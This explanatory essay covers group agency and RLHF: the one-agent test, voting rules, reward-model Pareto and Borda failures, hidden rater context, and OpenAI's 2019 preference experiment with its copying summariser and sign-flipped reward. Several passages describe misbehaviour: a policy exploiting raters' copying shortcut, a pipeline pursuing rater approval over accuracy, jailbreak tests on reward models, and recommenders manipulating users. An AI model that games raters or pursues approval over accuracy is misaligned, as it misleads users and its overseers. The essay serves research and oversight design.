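In the simple model of the reminder system, one agent chooses between texts and calls to maximise attendance. When only 40 percent of calls get through, it sends a text because expected attendance is 0.60 with a text and 0.50 with a call. In the detailed model, the critic revises a score and the actor responds by sending a text too. Jørgensen and colleagues prove (Proposition 17) that the two models agree for any probabilities in a system with two actions and two possible states. They agree because an accurate critic's scores are the average rewards, so choosing the higher score is the same as choosing the higher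 average reward.

The simple model has no critic, so it can represent changes to phone networks and patients but not an engineer freezing or corrupting the critic. We can therefore use the one-agent view to predict what the pair will do in a changed world, but we still need the detailed model to predict what happens when a component breaks. The pair's goal needn't surprise anyone, because the engineers chose the critic's penalty so that the pair would pursue the reward, and in the terms used for the clinic's letters, this system hasn't drifted.

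Proposition 16, by contrast, gives conditions that rule agency out. A group can't be an agent in any interesting sense if none of the components that make up its decision ever changes its rule, whatever happens elsewhere. This result assumes that the simple model keeps every distinction between inputs that affects the decision. Without that assumption, a fixed rule can look adaptive. For example, the clinic's script cuts every letter longer than a page. If an analyst records only "letters" without their length, and the drafting model starts to write longer ones, the script will seem to have become stricter. An analyst who also records the lengths can see that the script's rule hasn't changed.

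Components with the same goal can still fail the test. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two programs each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. Once both have settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they can stay there indefinitely. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. The one-agent model therefore leaves out something the pair can really do, so the pair fails the test. If each program instead assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would pick 1 and the pair would pass. The actor and critic have different objectives but pass because one's output is exactly what the other needs.

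### A thousand voters and three voting rules

An exact match is a lot to ask of real groups, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a one-agent model comes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen's satisfaction is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. A citizen gains from the first units of local pollution, gains less from further units, and suffers from the world's total. The interventions lower a for individual citizens, as a tax or a persuasive campaign might.

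In the detailed model, the citizens of every country respond to one another's votes until no one has a reason to change theirs. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a formula of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested its predictions on 500 others. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay at its pre-intervention level.

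| Voting rule | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG), payments make it worthwhile for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level that maximises the sum of their satisfaction. Adding up formulas of this shape gives another of the same shape, so a VCG country is exactly one agent by construction, which makes the result less impressive. The remaining error comes from the neural network. The researchers included the rule as a simple reference case and describe it as unrealistic.

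The median result is more informative because the arithmetic didn't guarantee it. Pollution is a single number, so voters can be ordered by how much of it they want, whereas the three judges couldn't be ordered this way. The median voter changes from one intervention to the next, but evidently not in ways that make the country hard to predict.

Under the third rule, a lottery picks one citizen in each country to decide alone. Each draw gives the country one person's perfectly coherent preferences, but the next draw gives it someone else's. The baseline error is nearly four times as large as under the other rules, which suggests that the choice of dictator affects pollution more than the interventions do. The figure is negative even though Jørgensen and colleagues gave the model one parameter that they had to estimate for the median rule. A network that ignored its input could roughly have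 matched the baseline, so the negative figure presumably means that the network fitted some noise, not that these countries have negative agency.

All three simulations use the same population, so the rule that connects the citizens must account for most of the difference. Agency in this sense also comes in degrees, since a one-agent model can be slightly wrong, badly wrong or useless. But the percentages depend on the baseline, the interventions the researchers tried and the formula they allowed a country to have, so they aren't a direct measure of how much agency a country has. The researchers offer the simulation as a proof of concept, and real voters behave less neatly than simulated ones.

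### Anything can maximise something

We can make any object an agent by giving it a goal that it can't fail to achieve. If every outcome has the same value, the rock in the pipe maximises value by lying there, as does everything else. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, notes a related problem with decisions made over time, where one can justify any behaviour with a utility function contrived to favour it. For example, such a function could give the rock the goal of being a rock of exactly that size.

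Jørgensen and colleagues reply that a constant utility makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantive ones. They call something a non-trivial agent if it acts rationally for some utility and responds differently to the same inputs under at least two settings of the surrounding mechanisms. The rock and a letter-cutting script with a fixed limit both fail this test, but the actor in the simple model passes because it switches from calls to texts.

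This excludes objects that never adapt, but taken literally it includes anything that changes for any reason. For example, a filter might have a bug that resets its threshold to a random-looking value whenever another team updates its software. The filter satisfies both halves of the definition, because it responds to a change elsewhere and is perfectly rational for a constant utility, which makes every threshold equally good. To show that a system has a meaningful goal, researchers still need to propose a specific one and check that it predicts the direction of the changes. Even then, more than one goal may fit, such as "fewer calls" and "calmer patients" at the clinic.

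Kosoy suggests counting only goals that concern a system's later observations or, better, distant parts of the world, because a system that affects nothing beyond its own outputs isn't influential in the way that makes agents dangerous. This would exclude the goal of being a rock but keep attendance at the clinic, which lies well outside the software that pursues it.

### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks the field lacks the mathematics to describe agents made up of other agents, such as states made up of citizens. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a lightly edited conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit (2024) calls for such a theory. He compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and board-game players all knew things about conflict but nobody had put that knowledge into one framework.

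Kulveit has three requirements for the theory. First, it should use the same kind of object at every level, so that a company and its employees are both agents. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Second, the theory should be rich enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense. Third, it should represent beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, such as a company's aim of making its employees more loyal. Ultimately, he would like to use the theory to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

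The causal approach meets the first requirement reasonably well, since it models both citizens and countries as decision-makers with utilities, but it does less to meet the others. It describes the state reached once everyone has finished adapting, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't naturally cover the learning that leads there. It would therefore be hard to use such a model to follow a company that gradually wears down its employees' independence.

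A commenter on Kulveit's post offered a toy model of when a group has a collective intention. An agent picks a decision d from a set of options, the world is in some state w, and the two together determine the probabilities of the outcomes. We can credit the agent with an intention if there is some belief about the world, which may depend on d, and some utility u for which its actual decision is the only best one:

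average of u(outcome) is higher for the actual decision than for any other d

The requirement that the best decision be unique rules out a constant utility, under which all decisions tie. To apply the model to a group, one treats the members' decisions as a single joint decision and everyone else as part of the world.

In the commenter's example, each of two players can show heads, show tails or flip a coin. Both may have a good reason to flip. If the first player wants the coins to match and believes that the second can foresee any deliberate choice and will show the opposite, then showing heads or tails always loses, while flipping wins half the time. So flipping can be intentional for each player separately, but not for the pair. Two flips produce the four possible results equally often, and the average value of the four is never higher than the largest, so the pair could always do at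 least as well by choosing a result directly. If one player shows heads and the other shows tails, without flipping, the pair can have a collective intention.

The commenter calls this model extremely simplistic. It also tests a group on only one decision, so two players who both happened to show heads would pass as easily as two who had planned it. Asking Kenton and colleagues' question about changed circumstances would distinguish the two cases. But the coin example does show, as the voting simulation also suggests, that a group can lack agency even when its members have it.

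### Trying the test on an RLHF pipeline

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their framework to check, among other things, whether AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other have in effect begun to cooperate. They don't report an experiment on RLHF, so any account of what one might look like is an extrapolation from the actor-critic case.

In that extrapolation, the policy corresponds to the actor, the reward model to the critic and the raters' judgements to the reward. But a critic keeps correcting its predictions as new rewards come in, whereas InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons that raters had already made. Giving raters new instructions in the middle of a reinforcement learning run would therefore not affect that run. Researchers would have to change the instructions, then collect new comparisons, fit a new reward model and train a new policy from the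 same starting point.

Kenton and colleagues give an example of why the whole loop matters. One of them, Tom Everitt, had earlier proposed with other colleagues that a recommendation system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. This was meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people's opinions. But if engineers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, which then changes the recommendations. The system may then still be adapting to its influence on people. The same concern applies to a reward model built from raters' past choices.

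Suppose the raters' new instructions are to prefer answers that express doubt when a claim may be wrong. Before training, the researchers write down the predictions of rival models that treat the pipeline as one agent. If the pipeline as a whole pursues accuracy, the new policy should express more doubt mainly where its confident answers tend to be false. If it pursues the raters' approval, doubt should increase wherever raters can't tell whether an answer is right, including on questions that the policy answers correctly. The researchers could distinguish the two by testing the policy on questions whose answers they know and the raters don't.

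As in the voting simulation, the researchers would need several changes of instructions, so that they could fit the translation from instructions to goals on some and test it on others, with "the policy will stay the same" as the baseline. They should also compare its predictions with a forecast from the components, which uses the reward formula and the KL penalty to work out how the new comparisons would change the policy. As a control, they could give raters the new instructions but train the reward model on the old comparisons. The policy shouldn't shift in that case, and if it did, something other than the new comparisons must have caused the shift.

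If "the pipeline pursues approval" predicted the new policies well and "the pipeline pursues accuracy" didn't, that would be good evidence of a goal that the instructions never stated. If no single goal predicted them, for example because the outcome depended on a quirk of some filter, the engineers would do better to look for a faulty connection in the pipeline. Either result would apply to the training process, including its raters, and wouldn't establish that the finished chatbot has the same goal. The experiment would also be expensive, since every change of instructions requires new human comparisons. Language models could replace the raters at much lower cost, but the researchers would then be testing a different pipeline.

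## A reward model that reverses a unanimous preference

Fitting a reward model to raters' comparisons can give a pipeline a goal that its instructions never stated, even if every rater is honest and the engineers make no mathematical errors. The fitting combines many people's preferences into one ranking, so it is a kind of vote, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has standards for judging it.

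Pareto optimality is one of the mildest standards for combining preferences. It requires that if everyone prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B. All the standard voting rules meet it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the usual way of fitting a reward model can violate it, giving B the higher score even when every rater prefers A.

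### Answers as points, raters as directions

The proof uses a framework that Ge and colleagues call linear social choice. Each answer is a point whose coordinates are its features, such as how detailed and how polite it is. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With two features, an answer at (x₁, x₂) gets the score

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The direction of the weight vector (w₁, w₂) determines how the answers rank, and its length determines how far apart their scores are. The raters also rank answers by their own weights, which the engineers don't know.

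Real reward models are more complicated, but the simplification has some basis in practice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that engineers can build a reward model by removing the last layer of a trained language model, using the remaining layers to produce features, and fitting a linear layer on top. However, engineers often train the features as well.

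The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses. It holds even if the engineers can see every rater's complete ranking of the answers, so asking for more comparisons of the same answers wouldn't help. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out an incorrect value in the published proof, but the theorem still holds with the correct value.

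### One rater and three answers

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduces the problem to a single rater. Suppose her weights are (0.5, 1) and the engineers must choose reward weights that form a vector of length 1.

| Answer | Position | Rater's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

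The only rater likes a best and slightly prefers c to b. The fitted reward reverses that slight preference by ranking b above c.

Each comparison adds log(1 + exp(−gap)) to the loss, where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. With weights (1, 0), the two comparisons involving a add 0.313 and 0.311, and the comparison of c with b adds 0.698. With the rater's own weights, which are about (0.447, 0.894) when shrunk to length 1, the comparisons involving a add 0.494 and 0.496, and the comparison of c with b adds 0.691. Ranking c and b correctly therefore lowers the loss by 0.007 on that comparison but raises it by 0.367 on the other two. The exact minimum is at about (1.000, 0.004), weights that give almost no weight to the feature the rater cares about most.

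Answers b and c are so close together that no arrow of length 1 can separate their scores by much. Answer a is far from both, so it dominates the loss. The problem would disappear without the limit on length, because engineers could multiply the rater's weights by 1,000. That would turn her gap of 0.005 between c and b into 5 and bring the total loss close to zero.

### How disagreement limits the length

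Engineers don't normally fix the length of the arrow, but raters who disagree have much the same effect. Suppose two raters prefer a to b and one prefers b to a. If g is the score of a minus the score of b, these comparisons add

2 log(1 + exp(−g)) + log(1 + exp(g))

This is smallest when g is log 2, or about 0.69. Beyond that, the dissenter's penalty grows faster than the other two penalties shrink. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 would now increase the loss enormously. If the raters' disputes cover enough different directions, they keep the whole arrow fairly short, and the fit again has to use that length where it reduces the loss most.

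Ge and colleagues' original example has six answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy note that four are enough. In the version below, two raters have weights (1, 2) and the third has weights (−1, 0). All three prefer d to c, but they disagree about every other pair.

| Answer | Position | Raters 1 and 2 | Rater 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
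| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

With no limit on length, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over all six pairs gives weights of about (0.33, 0.21), which score d just below c. The model has only two weights to set three score gaps (a, b and d, each measured from c). The weights that best fit the disputed preferences about a and b happen to put c and d in the wrong order.

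With a difference of 0.001, the ideal policy would favour c over d by only about 1 percent if the KL penalty's strength β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both equally often. But the same weights also score answers that no rater has seen. All three raters would clearly prefer a new answer at (−1, 1) to c, yet its reward is −0.12, and the ideal policy would give c more than three times as often as the new answer. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers, so the slope can matter much more later than it does for the training data.

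### Borda's rule inside the reward model

A reward model with no such restriction keeps every unanimous preference, but it can still rank answers in a way that surprises the people who built it. Suppose it can give each answer any score at all. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, no small change to any score improves the fit. Halpern and colleagues show that this happens exactly when, for every answer,

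average predicted chance of winning = average actual chance of winning

with both averages taken over the other answers it might face. The predicted chance rises with the answer's score, so an answer that actually wins more often must have a higher score.

This is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century. In its usual form, each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. If everyone ranks A above B, A gets at least one more point than B from each voter, so Pareto optimality holds. In the four-answer example, b and d would each get 5 points, and c would get 2.

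But the Borda count can go against a majority. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of most raters and beats both B and C by three to two. Yet B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. The fitted reward of B is about 0.31 higher than that of A, so the reward model predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, though only 40 percent do. If β is 0.1 and the starting policy gives A and B equally often, the ideal policy would give B about 21 times for every A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known weakness that RLHF inherits from Borda, since an option can beat every other one head to head and still lose.

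B may be a defensible answer, since nobody ranks it last, while two of the five raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable options, and mention the old complaint that this rewards blandness. A company could reasonably choose such a rule on purpose. In practice, though, engineers usually choose the Bradley-Terry loss as a statistical tool for recovering one true ranking from noisy judgements, and adopt the voting rule without intending to.

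Other components can then change the winner by accident. If the policy produces a second, slightly worse wording of A, and the raters rank it just below A, A gets 11 points and B gets 9, even though no rater has changed their mind. Language models produce many paraphrases, so the number of versions of each idea may reflect how engineers sampled the answers more than what anybody wants. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, though engineers must first decide which answers count as similar.

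A script can have the same effect. Many developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair and discard the size of the majority. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise comparisons they win, so A comes first. As with the three judges, the result depends on a procedural choice unrelated to anyone's opinion of the answers.

The raters could also change the result deliberately. If the three who like A falsely put B last, A wins with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4.

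### What the reward model doesn't know about the raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the Borda result in *Distributional Preference Learning* for "hidden context", their term for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model never receives, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' preferences therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose eight users in ten lose 0.05 units of benefit each from reading about the grants and two in ten gain 0.9. The average user would gain 0.14, but the comparisons would still favor leaving the grants out by four to one, because a comparison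 doesn't record how strongly a user prefers one answer.

Hidden context can also come from a company's own instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and honesty and the other half reward harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4 percent of the jailbreaks. The model trained on harmlessness alone did so for 3.7 percent, but it was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 percent.

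They then trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores, and judged answers by the low end of the range. An answer that is helpful but dangerous has a wide range, so it does badly. In the better of the two versions, the jailbreak figure fell to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary combined model. This method doesn't require knowing which instructions each rater was following. But it commits the company to caution wherever raters disagree, which would not suit the Pell Grant case well.

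No method can fully recover the strength of raters' preferences from ordinary comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss as distortion, which is the best average benefit any policy could give users divided by the average benefit the trained policy gives them. A distortion of 2 means users get half the average benefit they could have had. The paper assumes that each user's benefit lies between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses between answers by their own Bradley-Terry rule, where s is how sharply choices respond to differences in benefit. When s is large, someone with a slight preference chooses almost as consistently as someone with a strong one, so the comparisons provide little information about how strong a preference is.

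For large s, and without a KL limit, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about s. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee better than about s/2, which Nash learning from human feedback achieves. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival policy, rather than giving each answer a score. In the example with five raters, it would always choose A. When majority preferences form a cycle, it chooses at random among several answers.

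The gap widens when the policy has to stay close to its starting model. Nash learning still achieves about s/2, but the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with s. These guarantees show that RLHF's single reward model, which Gölz and colleagues describe as representing a "mythical user", can be a poor guide to the average of real users. They concern the least favourable population of users, so they don't show that RLHF serves actual users badly.

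### More flexible models

The four-answer reversal happens because the reward model has only two weights where it needs three. A more flexible reward model would fix this for those four answers. For example, a quadratic reward, which also uses the squares and products of the features, could give them any combination of scores.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem returns with more answers. For polynomials of any fixed degree, they construct a case with only three raters in which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. The construction uses 8 answers for quadratics and 112 for polynomials of degree 10. It arranges the answers so that the best possible scores lie on a tilted plane, which the polynomial reproduces exactly. It then adds a near-copy of one answer that every rater likes slightly more than the original, and places it just beside the original on the side where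 the plane slopes down, so the near-copy gets a lower score.

They proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, for any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that it also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but nobody has proved that.

In all these theorems, the reward model is fixed before the problematic answers are chosen. If the answers are fixed first, a flexible enough model can give each one any score and so match every unanimous preference among them. However, a model that flexible may have learned little about answers outside the training data, which it will have to score during reinforcement learning.

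### Repairing the data or the rule

Engineers can also restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards by changing which answers raters compare. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that if the arrows connecting the two answers in each pair have the same length and point in all directions equally often, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about answers outside the data. The proof requires at least two raters whose rewards point in different directions.

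Equal length prevents distant pairs from dominating the loss. In the single-rater example, rescaling every arrow to length 1 is just enough to put c back above b. An even spread of directions keeps common kinds of comparison from outweighing rare ones. Hollender and Kraiczy show that an even spread alone isn't enough, using a counterexample in which lengths vary with direction.

Rescaling is easy because it requires no new judgements. Covering all directions is much harder when there are hundreds of features, and may require engineers to reweight comparisons or collect new ones. Even if the data covers every direction equally, the reward may not follow the majority on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should, because a change from 49 to 51 percent support would then switch the reward entirely from one group's view to the other's.

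The other approach is to change the rule. Ge and colleagues designed one that fills the ranking from the top. Of the answers that a linear reward could put in each place, it chooses the one that wins the most head-to-head majority contests, but it never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. This ban is necessary because, as they also proved, no linear rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their rule assumes that some linear reward could reproduce each rater's ranking.

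Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption in an algorithm published in October 2026. It adds an adjustment to each answer's linear score, and finds the smallest total adjustment that satisfies all the unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as can be satisfied together. New answers have no adjustments, so only the linear part of the score can be used after training. A second version therefore also penalises mistakes in the linear part.

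They tested it on rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a question. Using 500 questions and 768 features, they counted how many of the raters' preferences each linear reward reversed.

| Fitting method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' second version | 0.44% | 1.72% |

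The improvement is large, but these are the same comparisons the researchers used for fitting. A fairer test would use new questions, since a method that fits its training data more closely doesn't always predict better.

### How often would this happen in a real pipeline?

The most common objection is that large groups almost never agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this for pipelines with many raters and think their results apply better to short lists of principles, with each principle treated as a rater. If a company wants answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, one answer can easily beat another on all three, and a reward model that prefers the worse answer would be hard to defend. Complete agreement is also less rare in small groups of people. The figures from Nasipuri and colleagues imply that about a quarter of the pairs they counted were unanimous.

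The failure does not depend on perfect agreement. If one rater in a thousand changed sides on c and d, the fitted weights would barely move, and the reward would still reverse the preference of the other 999. Halpern and colleagues defend the standard on similar grounds. They consider unanimity worth studying because it is the strongest signal raters can give, so a method that can fail to reflect it offers little assurance about weaker ones.

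One can also fairly object that the examples are contrived. Their designers gave two answers nearly identical features and chose the other answers so that the reward model would rank those two in the wrong order. Real data may seldom look like that, and real reward models have billions of parameters, many of which engineers adjust during training. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. But near-copies are common among a language model's answers, and two answers that differ by a single digit in a dosage may have very similar features.

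The theorems therefore show that honest raters and a fully minimised loss don't guarantee that a reward model will respect even the preferences everyone shares. They don't give a failure rate for any deployed system, and the 2.24 percent figure on the Habermas Machine data comes from a simple linear model. They also assume that raters' answers express their real preferences.

Checking the components separately wouldn't reveal this fault, because the raters recorded their true preferences and the training loss is as low as it can go. But engineers could test for it fairly easily by asking several raters to judge the same pairs, holding back the pairs they all agree on, and counting how many the reward model reverses. The test should include pairs of near-identical answers and pairs from late in reinforcement learning, when the policy has moved away from the answers the raters originally compared.

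## OpenAI's 2019 experiment with paid raters

The theorems about reward models assume that raters report what they really prefer. That assumption may have failed in one of the first attempts to train a language model on human judgements, which OpenAI made three years before InstructGPT. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues described the experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A programming error also made the training reward the opposite of what raters had asked for.

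### Raters inside the training loop

The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers gave it four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one cheerfully and the other with vivid description. The third was to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the fourth was to summarise Reddit posts, which often include the poster's own summary under the heading "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

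OpenAI hired raters through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They saw four outputs at a time and picked the best one. The reward model assumed that

P(rater picks answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

where r₁ to r₄ are its scores for the four answers. With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

In the summarization tasks, the policy kept writing summaries while raters judged earlier ones, typically within about 30 minutes. A script retrained the reward model 19 times during a run of two million practice summaries, and training paused if the raters fell behind. The reward model could therefore keep up with the changing policy, unlike InstructGPT's.

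The speed made it hard to check the raters' work. Scale mixed in test questions that several trusted raters had answered the same way, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. But some of those freelancers' choices might already have shaped the reward model by then. The test questions also used the original GPT-2's outputs, so they looked less and less like the other questions as training went on.

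The researchers explained each task with short instructions and up to about 100 worked examples. Two researchers picked the same answer out of four about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A researcher and a rater agreed only about 40 percent of the time.

This was good enough for the simpler tasks. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. Summarization needed 60,000 comparisons, and the results were much stranger.

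### A summariser that copied

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Raters preferred it to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Raters preferred it to a script that copies the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 that the researchers checked | 26 | 29 |

The raters rated the model highly but preferred the output of a script that needed no training. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), reports that the researchers disagreed with the raters and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

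Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to mark down summaries for including information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. GPT-2 already copied sometimes, those summaries were accurate, and training made them more common. Models that paraphrased more made more mistakes, such as swapping people's names. One model first learned to imitate human summaries and was then trained on raters' choices in the same way. It copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 30 percent on news, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate.

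This explains the policy's behaviour, but not why raters preferred copies to human summaries that were also accurate. The other explanation is that raters were saving time, because spotting a copied sentence is much quicker than checking a paraphrase against a long article. OpenAI describes the raters' shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it." On this account, the reward model correctly learned the shortcut, and the policy then learned to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

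Nobody watched the raters work, so the shortcut is inferred from their choices. A follow-up experiment supports that inference for one of the two datasets. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons in large batches instead of during training, gave raters regular feedback and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters agreed with researchers on 77 percent of two-way comparisons, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another. The new raters judged simple copying poorly on Reddit posts, although in 2019 raters had preferred the first three sentences to the human summary 97 percent of the time. On news articles, the new raters still preferred the first three sentences. The researchers checked those judgements by hand and generally agreed with them.

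So the 2019 raters may have been right about the news articles, which usually put their main points first, but taken a shortcut on the Reddit posts. The comparison is imperfect because the second team also filtered the posts by topic and summary length, but it suggests that better contact with raters changed what the pipeline rewarded. Some side effects remained, as the new models learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the largest model's advantage over one trained only to imitate.

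### A reversed reward

The second failure happened during the cheerfulness task. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The intended objective was the same as InstructGPT's core objective: maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the original GPT-2. Reversing this whole expression would normally produce gibberish, because the algorithm would then reward the policy for moving away from GPT-2's natural English. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty inside the expression. Two flips cancel out, so the penalty went back to normal and only the reward stayed reversed:

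−(r(x, y) + β × KL(π ‖ π₀)) = −r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

OpenAI never published the faulty lines of code. This reconstruction follows *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an explanatory video, and is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the model was optimized for negative sentiment while its language stayed natural.

Suppose the reward model gives a cheerful continuation a score of 1, a sexually explicit one −1 and a string of gibberish −3. Suppose also that GPT-2 produces the first two equally often and the gibberish a trillion times less often. If β is 0.5, the ideal policy under the intended objective produces about 55 cheerful continuations for every explicit one. Reversing the reward reverses that ratio. The reversed reward favours gibberish even more than explicit text, but GPT-2 produces gibberish so rarely that the policy would still produce it only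 about once for every 18 billion explicit continuations.

If the KL penalty had stayed reversed as well, training would have strongly favored gibberish. A policy that always produced gibberish would have gained about 13.8 points over one that always produced the explicit text because gibberish was less likely under GPT-2, and another 2 points because its score was lower.

The raters had instructions to treat explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. Explicit text therefore had some of the lowest scores of any fluent writing, which is why the policy soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was.

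The raters' disapproval may have made things worse. They could object to explicit text only by choosing something else. If they were judging new output throughout the run, each such choice would have helped the reward model to recognise explicit text, and the reversed objective would have pushed the policy further towards it.

### Who could have stopped the run

The researchers were asleep and found the problem only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, could have prevented it. It would have let any rater stop the training.

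Other industries have tried versions of this. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling incidents with AI models, reports that Amazon lets customer-service agents withdraw a product after complaints about defects. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on decisions at leading AI companies, stresses that nobody may punish a Toyota worker for pulling the cord. That protection would matter a lot to a freelancer whom Scale could drop for poor answers.

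A cord is useful only if somebody recognises the problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of a chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, where a gas leak killed four workers in 2014 after the control room misread several alarms. One rater who sees a few obscene passages can't easily tell whether the model is broken or such passages are part of the job. Under a California rule for oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge may order one. OpenAI could have adopted a similar arrangement, in which complaints from several raters woke an engineer.

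An automatic check might have worked too. In runs that collected labels during training, the researchers regularly showed raters two outputs from the current policy alongside two from the original GPT-2, to measure how often they preferred the new ones. Under a reversed reward, that figure should have fallen towards zero, and a script could have paused the run when it reached, say, 10 percent.

Neither safeguard would have caught the copying. The raters liked the copied summaries, so they had no reason to pull a cord, and the win rate looked excellent. Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters whose choices had trained it. The researchers found the copying by reading the summaries and measuring how much of the text was new.

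The reversed reward was a fault in one component. No participant wanted its result, and fixing the code removed it. The copying came from how the components interacted, though each worked more or less as designed. The reward model predicted the raters' choices, the policy raised its score, and the raters broke no explicit rule about copying. OpenAI had to change how it worked with raters to get a different result.

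The copying pipeline's goal is also less clear. It would copy many sentences whether it aimed for accuracy or easy approval. Posts in which the writer later takes back a statement could distinguish these goals, because a copy of that statement would look fine to a hurried rater but mislead the reader.

### What raters are supposed to contribute

Whether the copying counts as a failure depends on which of three roles distinguished by Coyne the raters had. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them. In the evidence role, raters supply independent information about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, raters have some right to settle the question themselves, because they represent the public as a sort of "mini-legislature".

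Coyne classes the raters' role in the 2019 experiment as extension, because the researchers taught the task with their own examples. In that role, raters who preferred copies were making mistakes. If their choices had instead been treated as evidence about readers' tastes, the 96 percent preference would have given the researchers a reason to doubt their own view. If the raters had had authority, OpenAI would have had to accept a summariser that copies.

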